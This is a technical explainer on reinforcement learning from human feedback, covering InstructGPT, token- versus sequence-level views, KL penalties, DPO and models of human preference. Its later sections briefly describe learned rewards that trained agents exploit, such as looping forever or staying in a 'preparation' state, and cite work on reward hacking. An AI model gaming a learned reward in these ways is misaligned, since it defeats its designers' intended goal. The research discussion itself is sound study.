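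Summarisation was harder. The model had to summarise news articles or Reddit posts in up to 75 tokens. The posts came from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which includes summaries by the people who wrote them. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model's summaries beat the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But they beat a simple program that copied the first three sentences only 45% of the time on Reddit posts and 40% on news. The trained model also mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that labellers favoured copying because it was quick to check. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers about 40% of the time.

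### From continuous labels to batches

In the Atari experiments, the reward model had needed new labels throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether this also held for text. In the offline version, labellers judged only texts from the original model, and the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. In the online version, labellers also judged the policy's latest texts. Three quarters of these labels were due by the halfway point, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

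The two versions did equally well on the style tasks, but labellers preferred the online version's summaries. For Reddit posts, the paper's introduction says they preferred these summaries 71% of the time, but its detailed results give 64%. For news, the figure was 65%. Ziegler and colleagues trained few models and saw large differences between runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

They nevertheless decided to give up continuous labelling, for three practical reasons:

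- Labelling, reward model training and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in any of them stopped the whole system.
- Researchers could not easily change one part and test it separately. To find a fault, they often had to switch back to offline training.
- Labels had to come back quickly, which left little time to check them. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

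"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed working in batches as a compromise between offline and online data collection. Labellers would judge a large set of texts, the reward model would learn from their judgements, and the policy would then train against the frozen reward model. The next batch would include texts from the new policy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is easier with a language model than with an Atari agent, because a pretrained model already writes fluent text and the KL penalty limits how far training moves it from that starting point.

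### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted the batch approach and returned to the Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, and aimed to produce summaries of under 48 tokens. Labellers chose between two summaries instead of four. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

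The first reward model was trained on 10,790 comparisons. About half paired two summaries from an early model, and the rest paired one of its summaries with a human-written one. Later batches added summaries from better models, including some that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of eight. The researchers had no fixed plan for these batches and chose whichever models seemed most useful at the time.

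The researchers also supervised the labellers much more closely. Labellers received detailed instructions and regular feedback, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. In one sample, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 figures for four options.

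Training now had an extra stage, in which the policy learned to imitate human-written summaries before reinforcement learning began. PPO treated each token as a time step, but the reward model gave a reward only when the summary was complete. Rewards were not discounted. The critic was a separate network from the policy, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, which was sensible because it had to predict, from an unfinished summary, the score the reward model would give the finished one.

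Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. These percentages do not show how often the smaller model would beat the supervised one in a direct comparison. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Part of its lead came from writing longer summaries, but labellers preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after a correction for length.

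These results are much better than those of 2019, but they do not show that labelling in batches is better than labelling continuously, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, a supervised starting point and better-trained labellers, and did not test each change separately.

### From one task to any instruction

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to almost any written request. Most of their prompts came from people who used OpenAI's models through a web interface, and they ranged from brainstorming and stories to questions and summaries. The models, called InstructGPT, were versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Training had three stages:

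1. Supervised learning. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. The reward model learned to predict which of any two responses the labeller had ranked higher.
3. Reinforcement learning. PPO trained the supervised model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with no further labels.

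A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers first shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data because each response appeared in several comparisons. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented this overfitting and was also much faster.

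The third stage ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues call this setting a "bandit environment" because each episode consists of a random prompt, one response and a reward. They still trained the policy with an algorithm designed for sequences of decisions. They applied the KL penalty at every token, and their critic estimated the value of unfinished responses, as in the summarisation work.

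They again used no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in Atari, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response would have almost no weight for the first token (0.99^999 is about 0.00004).

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Supervised learning alone gave a large improvement, so not all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. People had written the prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which may have favoured it, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3 and with labellers who had produced none of the training data.

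Reinforcement learning also made the models worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data reduced this decline.

### The two set-ups compared

| | Atari and simulated robots, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random behaviour | GPT-3 after supervised training on human-written answers |
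| Episode length | Thousands of steps; in Atari, one continuous episode | One response of up to 1,000 tokens |
| What people compare | Two clips of one to two seconds, usually from different situations | Four to nine complete responses to the same prompt |
| Where the reward arrives | At every step | At the end of the response, with a KL charge at every token |
| Discount factor | 0.99 for Atari, 0.995 for robots | 1 (no discounting) |
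| Dynamics (what determines the next state) | A game or a physics simulator | The chosen token, added to the text so far |
| Algorithm | A2C for Atari, TRPO for robots | PPO |
| Timing of labels | Throughout training | In batches, mostly on texts from supervised models |

The simpler dynamics also changed what people could compare. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could return a game or robot to an earlier state, so the two clips in a comparison usually started from different states. One clip could look better just because the agent started in a better position. With a language model, researchers can sample many responses to the same prompt, so every response in a comparison has the same starting point.

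People also judged far more behaviour relative to the amount of training than in Atari, where they saw less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between 132,000 and 297,000 responses, while the policy wrote 256,000 during reinforcement learning. But most of the ranked responses came from earlier models, so the labellers were not directly supervising the final policy.

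Success became harder to measure. In Atari, researchers could check a policy against the game's score. With InstructGPT, they judged quality mainly by collecting another round of human preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that RLHF took its algorithms from control problems, where success is clearly defined, and applied them to language, where values are often vague.

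### Changes since InstructGPT

Many later methods use the bandit description more directly. In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) sees no marked algorithmic difference between RLHF for large language models and the earlier work on translation. Several of the newer algorithms in the paper have no critic. One of them, RLOO, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If one of four responses earns 1 and the rest earn 0, every token of the good response gets a weight of 1 in the update, and every token of the others gets −0.33. Other algorithms still distinguish between tokens. REINFORCE++, for example, combines a final reward with a KL term for each token, and discounts both.

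Direct preference optimization (DPO) has neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning stage. It trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, Cai shows that the update has almost the same form as a policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; w\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

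In effect, the preferred response earns a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of −1. The weight $w$ is 0.5 when training starts from the reference model. It rises towards 1 if the policy shifts towards the rejected response and falls towards 0 as the policy shifts towards the preferred one.

The training of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, departs further from the InstructGPT recipe. Cai ran no experiments, but he notes from other groups' results that developers can skip the supervised stage with little loss, and that fixed rules have worked better as rewards than learned reward models. A rule might check whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. It can score each new response immediately, so developers do not have to choose between continuous and batch labelling. But this works only for tasks where a program can recognise a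 good answer.

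## Is a response one action or hundreds?

Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT's training a bandit problem but used PPO, which treats every token as a separate action. In their setting, the two descriptions give the same goal and, on average, the same update, though they lead to different ways of estimating it. The descriptions are no longer equivalent when something other than the model, such as a search engine, adds text partway through the response.

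### The two views

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token-level view as an MDP. The starting state is the prompt, and each action is the choice of the next token. Adding that token to the end of the existing text gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic. The episode ends when the model produces a special end marker.

In the sequence-level view, the prompt is the context and the complete response is the only action.

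Suppose a model gets the prompt "Does it rain in Bergen?" and can give only three responses: "No", "Yes, sometimes" and "Yes, often". Each word is one token, and we ignore punctuation and the end marker. The model starts with "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40% of the time. After "Yes", it continues with "sometimes" 75% of the time and "often" 25% of the time. In the token-level view, the model makes one decision if it says "No" and two if it starts with "Yes". In the sequence-level view, it makes one choice between the three responses, which have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

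The sequence-level view works because a list of tokens always produces the same text. *REBEL* (2024) notes that it also works for any MDP with deterministic transitions. A video game that always reacted the same way to the same buttons could be a bandit problem, with each complete sequence of button presses as one action. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game, or of the text. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this growth matters less for a pretrained language model, because the model gives almost all of its probability to a few tokens at each step.

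### The same objective and the same average update

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before token $t$. For "Yes, often", the probability is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and its logarithm is −0.92 − 1.39 ≈ −2.30. This formula requires a model that generates one token after another. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which can fill in many positions at once, so this simple product is not available for them.

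Now suppose that the only reward is a score $r(x,y)$ at the end, with a discount factor of 1. Both views then average the same scores over the same responses, so they have the same objective. For the update, we put the sum into the sequence-level policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

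The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over responses from the current policy. The right-hand side is the token-level policy gradient. The return from any token onwards is $r(x,y)$, because the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted. If the response "Yes, often" has a reward of 2, both versions make "Yes" more likely after the prompt and "often" more likely after "Yes", each with a weight of 2.

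Token-level and sequence-level algorithms compute the same update even for a single response, as long as neither subtracts a baseline. A token-level algorithm can subtract a different baseline at each token, while a sequence-level algorithm has one for the whole response. This difference changes the noise in the update but not its average.

### The KL penalty as a sum of token charges

The KL penalty splits up in the same way:

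$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

As before, ρ is the reference model and β sets the size of the penalty. InstructGPT's training applied a separate penalty term to each token in this way. If training raises the probability of "Yes" from 40% to 80% and that of "often" after it from 25% to 50%, the probability of "Yes, often" rises from 10% to 40%. The log of that fourfold increase is 1.39, and each token contributes 0.69.

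The average penalty over all responses is β times the KL divergence. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use this identity to show that the two views are equivalent when the discount factor is 1:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\rho(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the average is over texts from the trained policy. In the example, the divergence is 0.33 for the first word and 0.14 for the second. The model reaches a second word 80% of the time, so the total is 0.33 + 0.8 × 0.14, or about 0.45. Comparing the probabilities of the three complete responses gives the same number.

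With these penalties, the return from a token onwards no longer equals the reward for the whole response, because it leaves out the penalties for earlier tokens. Leaving them out does not affect the average update, because a token cannot change the penalties that came before it.

The penalties also depend on the parameters being trained. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), implementations usually compute them once, when the model writes the response, and then hold them fixed. This still gives the correct gradient on average for responses sampled from the current model. The omitted term is proportional to the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

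### Why the discount factor is 1

A response always ends, so its return is finite without a discount. A discount would also change the goal. Suppose response A has 100 tokens and a score of 1, and response B has 200 tokens and a score of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, A's score is worth 0.37 at the first token and B's is worth 0.27. Training would favour A, despite its lower score, because it is shorter.

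The result would also depend on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 3 from every score does not change the choices the reward model predicts, but the scores become −2 and −1 and their discounted values −0.74 and −0.14, so training would favour B. With a discount factor of 1, the constant does not affect which policy is best.

Lambert and colleagues say that RLHF becomes a contextual bandit problem because the discount factor is 1 and the model takes no further action after its response.

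### Where the equivalence ends

The derivation assumes that the scores are real final scores, that the responses come from the current policy, and that the model writes all of the text. Practical algorithms and tasks often break these assumptions.

A critic can bias the update when an algorithm bootstraps, that is, replaces the final score with the critic's estimate for the unfinished text. Suppose the three responses in the example score 0, 1 and 2. The original model's average score is 0.5, and its average after "Yes" is 1.25, so "Yes" has an advantage of 0.75. If the critic wrongly estimates 0.5 after "Yes", an update that relies entirely on this estimate gives the word no credit. This error cannot occur in the sequence-level view because there is no unfinished text to estimate.

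PPO usually has a setting, λ, that controls how much it bootstraps. At λ = 1, it uses the actual final score, and the average update is the same as in the bandit view. Lower values reduce noise but let the critic's errors affect the update. Brown and colleagues interpret bootstrapping more favourably. They prove that a modified version of PPO makes the same updates as an algorithm that learns action values, and such algorithms commonly use bootstrapping to evaluate a policy.

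**Reused responses.** Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Importance sampling corrects for this exactly by multiplying each response's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for all the response's tokens. PPO instead weights each token by its own ratio, as does GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt.

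Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show when this shortcut works. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,$$

and the token-level update approximates the sequence-level one. Suppose every token in a response of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more likely. The exact ratio is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the exact ratio is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. The longer the response, the smaller the changes must be.

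Even fresh responses can have ratios other than 1, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model often calculate slightly different probabilities. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network, called experts, for each token. There, a small difference can send a token to different experts. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model of this type, the simple policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method when each batch was used for only one update. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and a technique that kept each token's experts fixed.

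PPO clips each token separately, which means it stops pushing a token's probability further once its ratio has moved too far from 1. Suppose a good response has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7, and the upper limit is 1.2. PPO ignores the first token in that update and still trains on the other two. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSPO, which clips whole responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios. The mean here is 1.016, and the paper's upper limit was 1.0004, so GSPO would ignore the entire response.

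They argued that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward" and called GRPO's token-level objective ill-posed. In their experiments, GSPO ignored roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned more with the same compute. Five months later, the same team at Alibaba published the approximation above, which justifies token-level updates as long as the policies stay close. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for not distinguishing between the parts of a long chain of reasoning.

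If the model uses a search engine or talks to a user, it does not choose all the text in the episode. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) constructs a small MDP to show what this changes. In a version with a search engine, the model asks about the weather, the result is rain or sun with equal probability, and the model gets a reward of 1 for reporting it correctly. A policy that reads the result before answering always earns 1, while one that must choose all its words in advance earns 0.5 on average. A complete response is therefore no longer a single action that the model can choose at the start.

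### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, the objective with the penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right].$$

To derive the best policy, which Ziegler and colleagues used as a yardstick for PPO, we define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

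$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

When we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

| | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
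|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| "Yes, sometimes" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| "Yes, often" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | | 0.30 | 2.02 |

For β = 1, the three weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, and dividing them by their sum of 2.15 gives the probabilities. "Yes, sometimes" is slightly more likely than "Yes, often" because it was three times as likely under the reference model. With β = 0.25, the difference in reward matters much more, and without any penalty the best policy would always answer "Yes, often". Under the penalty, a response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

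The token-level view leads to the same policy. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the rule for each token from the formula for whole responses. This rule multiplies the token's reference probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the text, then rescales. For β = 1, this average is 1 after "No" and 3.89 after "Yes", so the best policy starts with "Yes" 72% of the time. After "Yes", it chooses "often" 48% of the time, and 0.72 × 0.48 is about 0.34, as in the table. Even the first token's probability depends on every possible ending, so nobody can directly calculate the best policy for a real language model.

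### From the formula to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to train a policy without a separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses a response's reward through the best policy, the reference model and $Z$. $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so it is far too large to calculate. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for two responses to the same prompt. It cancels:

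$$r(y^+) - r(y^-) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+)}{\rho(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-)}{\rho(y^-)}$$

In the example with β = 1, the first term is log(0.343/0.1) = 1.23 for "Yes, often", and the second is log(0.379/0.3) = 0.23 for "Yes, sometimes". Their difference is 1, which equals the difference in reward.

DPO replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training and uses the ordinary reward model loss:

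$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the person preferred, $y^-$ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function. The policy thus also serves as a reward model, and the reward is β times its log-ratio to the reference. Writing the reward this way rules out no possible preferences, because rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same choices and have the same best policy.

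In theory, DPO reaches the same policy as training a reward model and then optimising it perfectly, provided that people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, there are enough comparisons, and training finds the minimum of the loss. In practice, the two methods can produce different policies because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO generates new ones and gets scores for them.

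The cancellation also explains why DPO suits responses better than Atari clips. Two clips usually start in different states and stop mid-episode, so comparing them would also involve the values of their first and last states, which do not cancel.

Zhong and colleagues show that when the next state is random, the sum of the log-ratios contains an extra term for each step. This term measures luck, as the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed. Suppose the model writes exactly the same tokens in two episodes, including the same search query, but the search engine happens to return a page that leads to a reward of 2 in one episode and 0 in the other. The log-ratios are equal, so DPO predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either episode, while the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will prefer the lucky one 88% of the time. When the queries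 differ, DPO may reward the wording of a query for what was only good luck. The extra term is always zero when the model writes all the text.

### Reading a language model as a Q-function

A Q-function gives the return that an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then follows the best policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues started from the token-level MDP and arrived at the same DPO loss. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, the best policy satisfies

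$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\rho(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $a$ is the next token and $V^*(s)$ is the value of the text so far, with the future KL charges already subtracted. The right-hand side is the token's advantage. In the example with β = 1, the value is 0.77 at the prompt and 1.36 after "Yes":

| Token | Advantage |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0 − 0.77 = −0.77 |
| "Yes" | 1.36 − 0.77 = 0.59 |
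| "sometimes" after "Yes" | 1 − 1.36 = −0.36 |
| "often" after "Yes" | 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 |

The token "Yes" gets its own credit, although the reward arrived only after the complete response. A perfectly trained DPO model would encode these per-token advantages in its token probabilities without training on scores for individual tokens.

Each token's advantage shows only how that token changed the expected total reward, not which words people liked. A reward of 2 at the end of "Yes, often" and a reward of 1 for each word have the same total, so they predict the same choices between complete responses.

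To see whether a real model learns something similar, the team used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The model gave low rewards to the wrong words, while the rewards for most other words stayed similar. Two more examples, with false claims about a knee injury and an iPhone, showed the same pattern. The examples are promising, but the team did not measure how often the method finds the errors.

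The theory also implies that searching for a likely response from a DPO model amounts to searching for one with a high reward. With GPT-4 judging, keeping five candidate texts at each step instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10% to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the team took as a sign of over-optimisation.

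DPO training often makes even the preferred responses less likely. The theory also predicts this if the reference model was first trained on those responses. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own texts equals minus a KL divergence, so it falls below zero as soon as the policy changes.

The link between whole-response rewards and token values was known before DPO. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) proved that a reward for a complete sequence determines the best token-level Q-function when the objective also rewards randomness. In 2025, Brown and colleagues used this relationship to build a training algorithm that adjusts the policy so that its implied Q-values match estimates of the actual returns. With models of about a billion parameters, the algorithm optimised the objective about as well as PPO, and a language model acting as judge rated its responses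 better.

### Is the bandit view a simplification or a mistake?

Ahmadian and colleagues think the bandit view is right. They see no need to model unfinished text because the next state is certain, only complete responses have a real reward, and the discount factor is 1. They recommend REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, with the whole response as one action, and it beat PPO in their experiments. Zhong and colleagues start from the same facts but prefer an MDP with a reward for every token, which they obtain from a DPO model. They attribute some of PPO's weaknesses to applying an algorithm designed for many steps to a bandit problem with one reward.

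Both sides accept the same objective for ordinary responses, so they agree on which response is best. Ahmadian and colleagues' claim that modeling unfinished text is unnecessary is about estimation, specifically whether a critic's predictions reduce the noise enough to justify their errors. The mismatch that Zhong and colleagues describe is also about estimation, because giving PPO the whole score at the last token does not change which policy is best. By contrast, a discount factor below 1 would change the objective, and letting the model use a search engine would change the task.

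Zhong and colleagues also argue theoretically that token rewards make learning faster, by comparing how many responses a learner must try to find the best one. Suppose there are ten possible tokens, responses are five tokens long, and a strong model gives the best response a probability of at least 10%. A learner that gets one score per response may have to try all 100,000 responses, while one that gets a score for every token needs at most 100.

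But the second learner has more information because it observes each token's true reward. The result shows the benefit of that information, not of calling each token an action. Comparisons between complete responses do not provide true token rewards, so any token rewards an algorithm derives from them are estimates. Ahmadian and colleagues likewise limit their claim to rewards for complete responses, the only kind they tested, and leave open what happens when unfinished text receives real rewards.

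## What does a human comparison tell the reward model?

Whether a response counts as one action or hundreds, its score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices, so what the score means depends on why people chose as they did. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. People might instead judge how good the decisions were, including where they are likely to lead. The two accounts make the same predictions for two complete responses to the same prompt, but different predictions for clips and for single turns of a conversation.

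### Two accounts of a choice

The total reward in a clip is its partial return, because the clip covers only part of an episode. The partial-return account is the formula from the Atari experiments, $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B)$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available:

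$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t \in A}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

$V^*$ is the best policy's value for a state, and $Q^*$ is its value for an action in that state, both without a KL penalty here. The difference $V^* - Q^*$ is 0 for a best action and positive for any other. Its negative, $Q^* - V^*$, is the optimal advantage, meaning the advantage measured against the best policy.

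Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. In clip A it drives two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first account predicts that people will choose each one half the time. After clip A, the van can still reach the goal with a total loss of 10 points, the lowest possible, so the regret is 0. After clip B, it will lose at least 14 points in total, so the regret is 4. The second account predicts that 98% of people will choose A.

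The accounts also differ in how luck affects them. Buying a lottery ticket has a high partial return if it wins, but if the ticket was a bad bet, the regret is the same whether it wins or loses.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To compare the accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. The van earned $50 at its destination, lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and paid a small amount for each step. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

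The regret account predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the three typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The difference between the two accounts is modest, and both left much of the behaviour unexplained. Reward functions learned with the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, though both formulas worked when there were many.

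How people choose depends partly on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game and tried to move people towards one account or the other. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret worked for both accounts, and so did teaching them to calculate it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking about "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret. Most of these tests had only nine or ten people per group.

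Untrained people's choices already fitted the regret account better than the partial-return account. The researchers also taught people one of the accounts in the delivery game and then had them judge a different game. Only the partial-return training carried over to the second game, and those people's choices still fitted partial return less well than untrained people's choices fitted regret.

The Atari labellers were told to consider only events they could see, an instruction similar to the question about immediate outcomes. The partial-return formula may therefore have suited them better than it suited the delivery game's players.

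### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but developers train the reward model with the partial-return formula. Both formulas add up one number per step and compare the totals, so training finds the numbers that best fit people's choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) that these numbers are optimal advantages. In the van example, a step towards the goal would score 0 and a step away −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

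An agent can still learn well if it treats these numbers as rewards. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the highest possible return is 0, which the agent gets only by always choosing a best action. The best policies therefore stay the same for any discount factor. Learning also becomes easier because each mistake lowers the reward immediately. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the partial-return formula has worked so well despite describing people poorly.

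Researchers cannot detect a constant added to every step's score by comparing clips of equal length, which may be part of the reason they often give all episodes the same length. If every score is 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The van then gains a point each time it drives back and forth, so it does this forever instead of finishing. If the scores are too low, every loop loses points and the agent tries to end the episode. That does no harm in this game, but it would in a task where the agent should keep going.

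Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds with simulated choices based on regret. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the choices were noisy. In each of the 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that used the learned numbers as rewards with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from the sign of the best loop's total.

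One partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of an episode with empty steps whose true reward is 0. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. The researchers warn that an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging episodes often remains.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a worse failure, which can occur when the reward model scores states instead of actions. For example, a machine might wait 100 steps on average for an opportunity, prepare for one step and lose 1 point, collect 20 points at its goal, and go back to waiting. It can also stay in the preparation state indefinitely. Labellers approve of preparation because it leads to the goal. If their approval raises the learned reward for preparing from −1 to 1, staying there earns 1 point per step, while completing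 the cycle earns 21 points in 102 steps. The trained machine then gets the worst possible result, because it prepares forever and loses a point of true reward at every step.

An exact optimal advantage would prevent this, because staying in the preparation state is a bad action and would score below 0. Whether mistaking anticipation for reward is harmless therefore depends on whether the reward model gives credit for improving the situation or just for being in a promising one.

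### Why a complete response is simpler

Two complete responses to the same prompt start from the same state, each next state is certain, and nothing follows the response. Without randomness, the values of the states in the middle cancel, and the regret of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $V^*(x) - r(x,y)$. The difference in regret between two responses is then

$$\big[V^*(x) - r(x,y_B)\big] - \big[V^*(x) - r(x,y_A)\big] = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B).$$

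The difference in regret between two responses is the same size as the difference in reward, so the two accounts predict the same choices. If the best possible response has a reward of 2, responses with rewards of 2 and 1 have regrets of 0 and 1. The difference is 1 under both accounts, so the first response has a 73% chance of being chosen.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole episodes in control tasks for a similar reason: this brings simulated labels based on total reward closer to how people judge.

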